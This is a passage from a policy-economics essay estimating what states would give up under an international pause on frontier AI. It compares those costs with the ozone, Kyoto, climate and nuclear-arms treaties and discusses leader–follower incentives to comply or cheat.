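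Only part of the rent a leader's companies earn is a national gain, because the rest comes from customers at home. Suppose American companies sell $100 billion of AI services a year, $40 billion of it abroad, and a follower that has caught up forces them to halve their prices. If customers buy the same amount, the companies lose $50 billion. But American customers save $30 billion of that, so the country loses $20 billion. The larger the share of sales that goes abroad, the closer the country's loss comes to the companies' loss.

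In a mutual pause, a close follower gives up the chance to overtake but avoids falling further behind, which may be worth more. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up so sharply that the same lag in time produces a growing gap in capability. On a scale where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 100 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a follower that stays six months behind trails by about 6 points when the leader reaches 0 and by about 71 points when the leader reaches 100. If a state expects anything like this acceleration, an early pause protects it from the period when a small lag becomes dangerous. A state that expects steady progress, or thinks it is about to take the lead, would see much less benefit.

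### Chip suppliers

Taiwan and South Korea build few of the leading models, but they account for 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, as 김 reported in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향…"세계경제 하방 리스크, 기술주 변동성 변수"* (2026), a Korean article on the IMF's October forecasts. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, the fastest rate in the Asia-Pacific region, amid the AI boom (Focus Taiwan, *IMF sharply raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.7%*, 2026). It expects South Korea's to grow by 3.3%, up from 1.1% in 2025.

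Output figures understate what these countries have gained. When export prices rise faster than import prices, a country can buy more with the same production, so its income grows faster than its GDP. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds sizeable gains of this kind in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. If AI companies ordered fewer chips, prices would probably fall along with volumes, so income would fall by more than output.

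The IMF expects South Korea's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad, to rise from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. If a slowdown in AI reversed half of that rise, South Korea would lose foreign income worth about 6% of GDP. By comparison, Furman estimated that the end of the data-centre boom would lower American growth by half a percentage point in the first year. The 6% is an illustration, because other things also affect the surplus, but the United States would be very unlikely to lose as large a share of its income from cancelled chip orders.

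The losses would also fall on a narrow part of each economy. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five firms earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Focus Taiwan's *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026) reports that economists at the IMF's annual meetings advised Taiwan to use the boom to broaden its economy. According to 김, the IMF warns that disappointment with AI could hurt chip suppliers through lower demand, smaller capital inflows and losses on foreign shares. A planned pause might cause less panic than a sudden loss of confidence in AI, but chip orders would fall in much the same way.

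Whether chip suppliers' sales fall depends on the agreement. Gan's pause would let the stock of chips grow, so suppliers would keep selling, but that growth would also shorten the time a country has to respond to cheating. If the agreement stopped the stock from growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 12 months, but chipmakers would be left mostly with replacement orders. Negotiators would have to pay for more inspection, compensate the chip suppliers, or antagonize them.

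Countries that buy chips, by contrast, would regain some purchasing power if chips became cheaper. Aldasoro and colleagues find that those building digital infrastructure have lost purchasing power, partly because imported AI equipment has become more expensive.

### How the IMF divides AI's gains

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimate how much AI would add to GDP in different parts of the world over ten years. They start from a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

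regional gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI can strongly affect. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can obtain AI technology freely. The resulting productivity gains then go into a model of the world economy that adds investment and trade. The low case assumes that AI raises American total factor productivity by 1.5% over the decade, and the high case assumes 4.3%.

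| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Other emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American figures, 1.9% and 5.6%.)

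China's gain is about two-thirds of the American one. China is well prepared, but a smaller share of its workers do jobs that AI can affect. In farming, manufacturing and other industries that compete internationally, the share is 30%, against 43% in the United States. In local services and construction, it is 43%, against 67%. Cerutti and colleagues note that this method may miss gains from combining AI with robots. If robots improve quickly, China could lose considerably more from restraint than the table shows, because it has so much manufacturing.

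These figures are more useful for ranking countries by their losses than for estimating how large those losses would be. Like the task-accounting estimates they draw on, they provide little information about future models. They also don't count AI companies' profits as a separate source of income, so they probably understate the gap between countries that own the models and those that rent them.

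Later work is consistent with this ranking. Barhoumi and colleagues reproduced the estimates in April 2026, and participants in their workshop again expected advanced economies to gain most, above all the United States. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) notes that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which most of the gains occur. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a similar result for the short run. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) includes newer scenarios in which AI adds 0.6 percentage points or more to annual productivity growth. But it applies the same gain to rich and poor countries, and calls that assumption especially optimistic for the poorer ones.

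### What poorer states would lose

For most poorer states, restraint means waiting longer for better AI that somebody else builds. If the gains in the table's high case arrived evenly over ten years and an agreement delayed all of them by two years, output during the decade would be up to 1.1% lower in the United States and 0.5% lower in low-income countries. These figures overstate the loss because they include gains from existing models.

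The poorest countries are also far from making full use of the AI that already exists. According to the World Bank, low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Only one person in four there used the internet in 2022. Smaller models that run on a phone with a poor connection could already help farmers identify crop diseases or give pupils individual lessons. A cap on the most advanced models would block very few of these uses. Middle-income countries, which account for 40% of ChatGPT use, have more reason to care about the next generation of models.

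How an agreement affects access to AI could matter more than how long it lasts. Cerutti and colleagues also model a scenario in which export restrictions and similar barriers halve AI's productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. In that scenario, those regions lose about one percentage point of GDP after ten years, roughly twice the loss from the two-year delay above. An agreement that tracked every advanced chip could create similar barriers by accident, if suppliers decided that small customers weren't worth the paperwork.

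Poorer states may also depend on the trailing state. Cerutti and colleagues take some hope from DeepSeek, whose model reportedly needed less computing power and less advanced chips than rival models. MIRI's cap would rule out another training run of that size.

Some poorer states would gain time to set against these losses. Many countries have grown rich by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Barhoumi and colleagues report that workshop participants expect AI-driven robots to bring some of that manufacturing back to advanced economies, and investment to leave less prepared countries. If the participants are right, a delay would let today's exporters grow for a few more years under the old conditions. The value of that time depends on how they use it, and the IMF's work does not estimate it.

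### What governments say and what they do

A government's policies are usually better evidence than its speeches of what it thinks restraint would cost.

In its public statements, the United States treats AI as a race for growth and security. Tanner and colleagues report that an American official stressed adoption and economic growth at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, and that the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach in June. US policy is consistent with these statements. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but the order explicitly does not require licensing. A memorandum issued three days later orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The US government would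 therefore probably see anything that slowed American companies or restricted its own use of AI as a major sacrifice.

The United States also tries to slow Chinese companies down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has impeded progress towards international safety rules. Slowing a rival doesn't directly raise American output, so the policy makes most sense for a government that cares about its relative position. Such a government has a strong motive to cheat on an agreement, but it might also value one highly, because a verified pause would stop Chinese progress more completely than American policy has.

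The usual American objection to a pause is that it would help China. Witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that halting AI development in America would give China more power, Fox News reported. That is a good argument against America stopping alone, but it doesn't apply if China stops too, though anyone who doubts that inspectors could catch China cheating will see little difference between the two cases.

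Amodei shares this fear, writing in September 2026 that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a passage from November that Lifland quotes, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for the same reason. He proposes instead to slow down only as much as the American lead allows.

Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so a deal with China is probably necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" that spreads the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

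So the two agree about the danger of losing to China and disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. In Gan's scenario, the time needed determines how much a deal to pause together would help. A 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if only the leader observes it, and to 27% if both countries do. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause can continue, and after 36 months the chance is down to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, and much would depend on how carefully the follower develops AI afterwards.

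Chinese policy is harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing a race date from a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article argues that the idea of a race may misrepresent China's aims. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* says the Chinese government considers AI crucial to "comprehensive national power" and prioritizes applying it in factories, public surveillance, the armed forces and science.

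If that description is right, China would give up less by pausing frontier development than by banning the use of AI in industry, and its leaders might accept a pause much more readily. But China has a fifth of its rival's computing power, so it has good reason to concentrate on applications whatever it would prefer, and its priorities could change if it got more chips. China's diplomacy doesn't settle the question. At a conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. The plan China published there covers security governance as well as computing and open ecosystems, so it is compatible with an interest in safety, but it doesn't show what China would give up for safety.

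Most other governments seem to worry more about being left out than about AI moving too fast. When the UN consulted interested groups before its July meeting, only governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The 34 countries that joined the American statement and the 29 that signed up to the Chinese organisation were all backing projects that promise more AI. Signing either commits a country to little, so this is weak evidence about any single government, but it suggests that smaller states would ask for access and help in return for supporting restraint. The UN panel adds that countries are divided by who can influence the development of AI as well as by who can use it. An agreement written by the United States and China alone would not address that difference in influence.

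### Does a freeze favour the leader or the follower?

The answer depends first on what an agreement freezes. It could stop each country where it stands, so that a follower six months behind stays six months behind. Or it could set a common ceiling and let every country below rise to it. If the leader were already at the ceiling, Gan's follower would catch up in 12 months without violating the agreement.

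Under the first kind, the leader keeps its better models and, in the American case, about five times as much computing power. It can use that power to serve more customers during the pause and to move faster afterwards. Even cheating might not give the follower a lasting lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower starts a secret programme on the first day of a 36-month pause and passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower would gain much only if it used its temporary lead to do something decisive, and armed forces rarely adopt new technology that quickly.

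There are also good reasons to think even this kind of freeze helps the follower. It ends a race the leader was winning, when its lead might have been about to widen. It gives the follower months or years to study methods that the leader can no longer improve, and inspectors would find it hard to tell study from preparation. And while nobody can build better models, countries compete over who uses the existing ones best. If China is as good at applying AI as its government intends, it could gain on the United States economically and militarily, even though the United States would still have better models.

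Stopping both countries where they stand probably favours the leader for the first year or two, as long as inspections work. After that its advantage is less secure, because the growing stock of chips makes it easier for the follower to break out of the agreement. A common ceiling favours the follower from the start. MIRI's cap falls between the two. Nobody could lawfully train a model as good as the best existing ones, yet MIRI expects the United States to lose its lead.

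A leader that bargains for the most favourable terms may also get an agreement that doesn't last. In Gan's main scenario, each country expects half the control if they race. If the leader instead expects 60%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more from a secret advance, and the agreement holds only until month 2.9, compared with month 25.7 if the leader expects 45%. The United States might therefore have to let China come somewhat closer during a pause, or offer it something else of value, to give it a reason to keep complying.

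## How does the price compare with past treaties on ozone, climate and nuclear arms?

On the middle estimate given earlier, a two-year pause would cost the United States about a fifth of one year's GDP. Governments faced similar decisions when they considered treaties to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, cut greenhouse gas emissions or limit nuclear arms. Economists published cost estimates for the ozone and climate treaties in advance, and the ozone estimates were later checked against actual prices.

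### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989, cut it by 20% in 1993 and halve it in 1998. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

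The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) that these limits would cost Americans between $20.8 billion and $39.5 billion through 2075, in 1985 dollars and at a discount rate of 2%. Only $1.0 billion to $2.7 billion of that falls before the end of 2000. The estimates vary mainly with how quickly industries adopt alternatives. In the cheaper scenario, CFC prices don't rise before 1993, because enough users can cut back at no cost or even save money.

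EPA valued the expected benefits at about $3.6 trillion, about 170 times the cost in the cheaper scenario. Nearly all of this came from avoided skin cancer deaths, valued at $3 million each. The result was sensitive to the discount rate, but even at 6% the avoided deaths were worth about 12 times the cost.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that on EPA's numbers the United States would have gained even by making the cuts alone, with benefits of $1.4 trillion for the same $21 billion cost. American companies, above all DuPont, also saw a chance to sell substitutes abroad. A country in that position doesn't need persuading to join a treaty and has little reason to cheat on it.

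American consumers would have paid most of the US costs. EPA also expected them to pay CFC makers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, because limits on supply would let the makers charge more. EPA didn't count this as a cost to the country, since the money would pass from one group of Americans to another. A cap on AI could also raise prices if it protected the companies that already had the best permitted models, but customers in other countries would have no share in the resulting profits.

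Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries got ten extra years before their cuts began and a fund that started with $400 million. Sunstein puts the treaty's global cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, against benefits of about $1.1 trillion, a rough estimate based on a 1997 Canadian study.

Some critics expected much higher costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost of the American phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the lower figure is about 16 times EPA's highest estimate for the years to 2000. But the two estimates cover different policies. By the time of the Institute's paper, governments had agreed to end CFC production by 1996 instead of halving it, which left owners of working equipment much less time to replace it.

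The best measurements give mixed evidence on whether the ozone treaty cost less than expected. Sunstein, like many others, says it did, and credits innovation. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compares advance estimates with the market prices that users later paid, which reflected the cost of giving up the next kilogram of CFCs as the supply of permits shrank. Estimates from May 1986, before the treaty, were far too high for the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and slightly too low for CFC-113. Estimates from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

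The 1986 figures came from RAND and the 1988 figures from EPA, according to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). Chemists worked hard on substitutes in the 27 months between the two sets of estimates, and EPA could use what they had learned. EPA's pessimistic scenario was about right for the cuts of 40% to 60% that users had made by 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes part of the remaining error to governments' later decision to speed up the phase-out, which EPA couldn't have known about.

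Prices show only the cost of the last and most difficult cuts, so Sunstein could still be right about the total cost. But nobody seems to have measured the total, and the one careful test of EPA's estimate found that the estimate was too low.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required richer countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The American target was 7%. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

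Estimates of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States in 2010 differed by a factor of sixty. President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers put the loss as low as 0.07% of GDP. The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's independent statistical agency, put it as high as 4.2%. *Climate Change* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains the gap.

| Estimate for 2010 | Cuts bought from other countries | Loss of GDP | Cost of cutting one more ton |
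|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton's advisers, lowest | Many, including from poorer countries | 0.07% | $14 |
| Clinton's advisers, highest | None | 0.55% | $192–200 |
| Energy agency, lowest in GAO's table | Many | 1.0% | $67 |
| Energy agency, highest | None | 4.2% | $348 |

Trading explains about half of the gap. Under the treaty, a country could pay another to make cuts on its behalf, and cuts were much cheaper in Eastern Europe and the developing world. Without trading, the advisers' estimate rises about eightfold, from 0.07% to 0.55%.

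The other eightfold difference, from 0.55% to 4.2%, comes mostly from the models. The advisers' model assumed that the economy adjusts smoothly over the long run. The energy agency's model included short-run disruption, such as workers losing their jobs when energy prices jump. The agency also assumed growth of 2.3% a year instead of 2.1%, so its projected economy is about 3% larger by 2010 and has more emissions to cut.

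The loss should shrink if the disruption is temporary, and the Energy Information Administration expected it to. Its *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* puts GDP only 0.2% to 0.8% lower in 2020. The report's summary also gives a lower minimum loss for 2010 than GAO's table does, 0.1% instead of 1.0%. But the agency also reproduces a model from the consultancy Charles River Associates in which the loss grows, from 2.1% of GDP in 2010 to 2.4% in 2020.

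The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated the total cost rather than a single year's loss. Sunstein reports their figures for the United States as present values: $91 billion with worldwide trading, $325 billion if only the richer countries traded, and $852 billion with no effective trading. He also cites an industry-funded study in which the forecasting firm WEFA predicted losses of $300 billion in GDP and 2.4 million jobs. He considers WEFA's numbers wildly inflated but notes that they got a lot of publicity.

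The burden was very uneven. In Nordhaus and Boyer's $325 billion case, the United States would have paid more than the treaty's net cost to the world, $217 billion, because Russia and Eastern Europe would have gained by selling permits. Russia had permits to sell because its target was 100% of its 1990 emissions, which had already fallen to 70% of that level when its economy collapsed.

American opponents of Kyoto did not rely on the mid-range estimates. In July 1997, before the treaty or most of these estimates existed, the Senate voted 95–0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or could seriously harm the US economy. In 2002 a White House official told Congress that Kyoto would have cost "up to $400 billion" in 2010, a figure GAO traced to the highest of the energy agency's six scenarios. The exemption for China and India mattered at least as much as the cost, and a treaty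 that slowed American AI while leaving a rival unrestricted would surely meet the same objection.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so nobody can check the estimates of what compliance would have cost it. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some of them by buying credits. But much of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe and the recession after 2008, so their experience is a poor guide to what deliberate cuts would have cost.

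### Climate targets for 2050

Newer estimates cover the whole world and a much longer period. The 2022 report on cutting emissions by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compared policies that would probably keep warming below 2°C with those in place at the end of 2020. In the models it assessed, the stronger policies lower world GDP in 2050 by 1.3% to 2.7%, or 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points of growth a year over three decades. The world economy still at least doubles in that time. Holding warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, lowers GDP in 2050 by 2.6% to 4.2%.

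These figures leave out the damage that limiting warming would prevent. They are also averages, and countries that sell fossil fuels would lose more. It is too early to say whether the models are right.

### Nuclear arms

Nuclear weapons cost money to build and maintain and earn nothing, so limiting them can save a government money. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution book edited by Stephen Schwartz, finds that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, or nearly $100 billion a year. More than half went on the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the warheads. The book puts the cost of dismantling weapons at only about $31 billion.

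By the late 1990s the country was spending about $35 billion a year. The difference of about $60 billion equaled 0.7% of GDP in 1996. Most of that saving came from the end of the Cold War, and treaties such as START, which cut long-range weapons, mainly helped preserve it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a clearer example. The Nixon administration had planned about a dozen sites to shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two each, and a 1974 amendment reduced that to one. The Army finished its site in North Dakota in 1975, and the House voted to close it the day after it became fully operational. Congress might have cancelled most of the other sites anyway, but under the treaty neither country had to build more sites to keep up with the other.

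Arms limits don't always save money. To win military support for the first limits on long-range missiles, the Nixon administration promised to press ahead with a new submarine and a new bomber. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it built laboratories and supercomputers to check its warheads without explosions, and that programme soon cost more than $4 billion a year.

Arms treaties saved taxpayers money, but weapons makers and the towns around their factories lost business. AI companies would lose much more from restraint than weapons makers did, because they sell their models to ordinary customers as well as to governments. Some of their spending only keeps them level with rivals, which is closer to spending in an arms race, and a joint pause could save part of it, as the analyst Luria suggested.

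### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers expected nuclear explosives to transform construction and mining. The US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop them for such uses. Its supporters, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed to blast a harbour in Alaska, dig a new canal across Central America and release natural gas from rock that ordinary wells couldn't drain. Blasting looked far cheaper than digging. In 1962 one test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide.

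Hopes of using nuclear explosives for civil projects, such as digging canals, complicated the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The same explosives could destroy a city, so the treaty had to forbid countries without nuclear weapons from having them for any purpose. Brazil and India objected that they would lose a valuable technology while the nuclear powers kept it.

Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in effect offered countries without nuclear weapons a replacement for the peaceful explosions they gave up. It promised them a share in any benefits from such explosions, without discrimination. The charge for the explosives would be "as low as possible" and would exclude the cost of research and development. India stayed out of the treaty anyway and called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion.

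No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American commission reported in 1970 that using nuclear explosions to dig a canal was neither technically proven nor acceptable to other countries. Between 1967 and 1973, Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, set off explosions at three gas fields. They released gas, but it was slightly radioactive, utilities did not want to sell it, and there was too little to pay for the explosions. The programme ended in 1977. Drillers later reached similar gas by fracturing the rock with high-pressure water.

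Restraint may have caused some of this failure. A 1963 treaty banned explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, which made large excavations very hard to do legally. But the Soviet Union continued much longer, setting off more than 120 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, and its program gives some idea of what other countries missed. The explosions put out runaway gas-well fires, made underground storage caverns and helped geologists survey deep rock. They were useful but didn't transform the Soviet economy, and one left a radioactive lake in Kazakhstan.

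China still wanted to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes when diplomats negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s. It gave way in 1996, after the other countries agreed that a later conference could reconsider the question. A clause like that is a small concession and might make an AI agreement easier to accept, since a government would give up the technology only until better evidence arrived.

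Plowshare is the closest parallel to AI restraint among these cases, because governments gave up something whose value nobody knew. It gives good reason to be sceptical of developers' estimates of a technology's benefits, but only weak reason to expect that AI's benefits will vanish too. People already pay for AI and use it at work, whereas Plowshare produced craters but had no satisfied customers. The parallel fits better for the most ambitious claims, such as decades of growth above 10%, which depend on AI models that nobody has built.

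### The cases in common units

Most of these estimates come in different forms, so the table converts them to make them comparable. The last column shows the total loss relative to one year's GDP.

| Case | Original estimate | Conversion | Points of growth a year | Total loss, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, US (EPA) | $20.8–39.5 billion through 2075 | Divide by 1985 GDP, $4.3 trillion | Under 0.01 | 0.5–0.9% |
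| Kyoto, US (Clinton's advisers) | 0.07–0.55% of GDP in 2010 | Divide by 12 years for growth; multiply by the treaty's 5 years for the total | 0.01–0.05 | 0.4–2.8% |
| Kyoto, US (Nordhaus and Boyer) | $91–852 billion | Divide by 1996 GDP, $6.9 trillion in 1992 dollars | – | 1–12% |
| Kyoto, US (energy agency) | 1.0–4.2% of GDP in 2010, 0.2–0.8% in 2020 | Divide by 12 years for growth; add up 2006–2020 for the total | 0.08–0.35 until 2010 | 7–29% |
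| Warming below 2°C, world (IPCC) | 1.3–2.7% of GDP in 2050 | Divide by 30 years for growth; add up 2021–2050 for the total | 0.04–0.09 | 13–26% |
| Nuclear arms, US (*Atomic Audit*) | About $60 billion a year less spending | Divide by 1996 GDP, $8.1 trillion | – | A saving of up to 0.7% each year |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | No reliable figure | – | – | Probably close to zero |
| Two-year AI pause, low case | $1.5 trillion | Divide by GDP of $30 trillion | 0.5 during the pause | 5% |
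| Two-year AI pause, middle estimate | $6 trillion | Same | 2 during the pause | 20% |
| Two-year AI pause, high case | $49 trillion | Same | 7 during the pause | 164% |
| Twenty years without AI agents (RAND) | 1.2–2.8 years of GDP | Multiply by 100% | 2.6–3.8 | 120–280% |

Two of the totals required a guess about the years between the published figures. Each year's loss goes into the sum

total = sum of L(t) × [(1 + g)/(1 + r)]^t

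where L(t) is the share of GDP lost in year t, g is economic growth and r is the discount rate, 5% in both cases. For the IPCC range, the loss rises evenly from zero in 2020 and g is 2.5%. For the energy agency's Kyoto range, it rises evenly from zero in 2005 to its peak in 2010, then falls evenly until 2020, and g is 2%. The price years in the Nordhaus and Boyer row may not match exactly. EPA discounted at only 2%, so at 5% the Montreal total would be even smaller.

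The middle estimate of the cost of an AI pause is more than twenty times the expected cost of the ozone treaty. It is about the same as the cost of three decades of climate policy strong enough to keep warming below 2°C, and governments have promised to spend that much on climate policy. But climate policy spreads the loss over decades, lowering growth by less than a tenth of a point, which voters could hardly notice, while a pause would lower growth by two points in each of two years.

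In the low case, a pause costs less than many estimates for Kyoto, which the United States refused to ratify. In the high case, and in RAND's comparison of twenty years with and without agents, the cost is far higher than that of any environmental treaty. The cost of restraining AI is also unusually uncertain. The highest of the three totals for a two-year pause is more than thirty times the lowest.

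Past treaties probably lead us to underestimate the cost of restraint, because governments mostly sign treaties that cost them little. They adopted the Montreal Protocol partly because its cost was low, and the expensive versions of the Kyoto Protocol never took effect in the United States, which would have paid the most. The average cost in the table would be higher if every proposed treaty had become law.

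### A substitute for a known product

Refrigerators still keep food cold without CFCs, so the cost of the ozone treaty was the extra cost of the substitute, a tiny part of what refrigeration is worth. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2,000 for a refrigerator that costs $600. If a new coolant adds $10 to the price, the buyer loses $10, whereas a treaty that banned refrigerators altogether would have cost the same buyer $1,400.

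Economists can estimate the cost of cutting emissions fairly well because engineers can list the alternatives and price them. The EPA did this industry by industry, down to the equipment that garages would use to recover coolant from cars. Nobody can list and price the alternatives to a medicine that a future model might discover.

EPA's figures show how much costs can rise when substitutes are late. In its higher-cost scenario, the price of CFCs would rise by about $4 a kilogram in 1993. If the new chemicals arrived two years late and industries were slow to find other ways to cut CFC use, the price would rise by $50, the model's upper limit, and the cost to the economy through 2000 would be 56% higher. If industries found those other ways quickly, the same delay would change almost nothing.

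Existing models are the nearest thing to a substitute for stronger AI. By the earlier calculation, wider use of them could deliver nearly half of the productivity gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, so a pause in AI development would forgo the rest. Human researchers could also make some of the discoveries that stronger AI would have made, but later. Neither would replace an AI that did nearly all research by itself, and the largest estimates are based on such an AI.

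The uncertainty also has a different source. Before the Montreal Protocol, economists knew how many tons of CFCs people used and what for, but were unsure how much it would cost to replace them. Economists don't yet know what people would give up if states restrained frontier AI.

### Do people overestimate the cost of restraint?

Environmental campaigners often argue that regulations cost less than forecast, and supporters of an AI pause could argue the same. The evidence partly supports the campaigners. Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' cost estimates for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the same rules. The estimates of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. The usual explanation for the overestimates is that companies innovate and find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. In the most famous case,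 industry warned that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations could cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150.

Many regulations cost less in total than forecast because companies cut less pollution than regulators had planned, which also made the benefits smaller. Per unit of pollution, cost estimates for federal environmental and workplace rules were too low about as often as they were too high. Only rules that worked through prices or tradable permits consistently cost less than forecast. An AI agreement would look cheap for the same reason if companies went on developing models it was meant to stop.

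Later reviews are also cautious. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, call the older evidence "largely suggestive". They examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that companies complied with nearly 70% of the rules in substantially different ways than EPA had expected. Few of the studies could measure a rule's total cost. Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, discusses a claim by the White House budget office that regulators underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them.

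*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), an EPA working paper, argues that forecasters aren't necessarily biased even if a clear majority of their forecasts are too high. Suppose the true cost of a rule is $80 million in four cases out of five and $180 million in the fifth. The average is $100 million, so a forecast of $100 million is right on average but too high 80% of the time. The possible losses from an AI pause are lopsided in the same way. A pause would most likely cost a moderate amount, but it might delay an enormous boom. A correct estimate of the average cost would therefore usually turn out too high, and a government that marked it down for that reason would be making a mistake.

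There are good reasons to expect that the losses from restraining AI are somewhat overestimated too. The companies that know most about the technology would lose the most from a pause, and their losses include gains that would only have come at another company's expense. Firms would probably find more uses for existing models than economists can list today, just as engineers found more ways to do without CFCs. Predictions of explosive growth also come partly from people building the technology, as the predictions for Plowshare did.

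Regulation gets cheaper mainly through innovation, but that may not apply to limits on AI. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because chemists invented coolants that worked as well as CFCs and spared the ozone layer. If a programmer finds a way to get the forbidden AI capabilities from a permitted amount of computing power, that defeats the agreement, because the danger comes back with the benefits. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research on algorithms for this reason. Innovation could reduce what states give up only if it makes AI more useful without making it more dangerous, or speeds up safety research so that the pause can end sooner.

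The record also leaves out the largest cost of restraining AI. Harrington and colleagues list equipment and running expenses among the costs that regulators normally count, and "retarded innovation" and discouraged investment among those that regulators leave out. That omission may not matter much for a rule on coolants, but slower innovation is nearly the whole cost of restraining AI. If anything, economists could be underestimating it, since task accounting leaves out new products and GDP misses much of the value of longer lives.

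A government should therefore discount companies' warnings and perhaps the forecasts of short-run disruption, which resemble past estimates that proved too high. It has no comparable reason to discount estimates of the growth it would give up. Hammitt's study also gives reason for caution, because the estimates for CFCs went from mostly too high to too low in just over two years.

The government should expect inspections to cost more than planned. Harrington and colleagues note that public projects, unlike regulations, usually exceed their budgets, partly because the agency and its contractors both want the programme to grow. A system to monitor the world's data centres would be a public project, and there is no earlier system to copy.

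## How much forgone value would lower risk justify?

The middle estimate of $6 trillion for a two-year pause leaves out the chance that a catastrophe destroys the gains anyway. If that chance is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × $6 trillion, so a 10% risk lowers it to $5.4 trillion. This correction is small unless the danger is very large, and it matters much less than the value of the lives that a lower risk would save.

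The gains and the danger are also linked. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI able to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. A government that expects the $49 trillion high case shouldn't assume the risk is as low as it would be with a slightly better chatbot.

### What is a lower risk of death worth?

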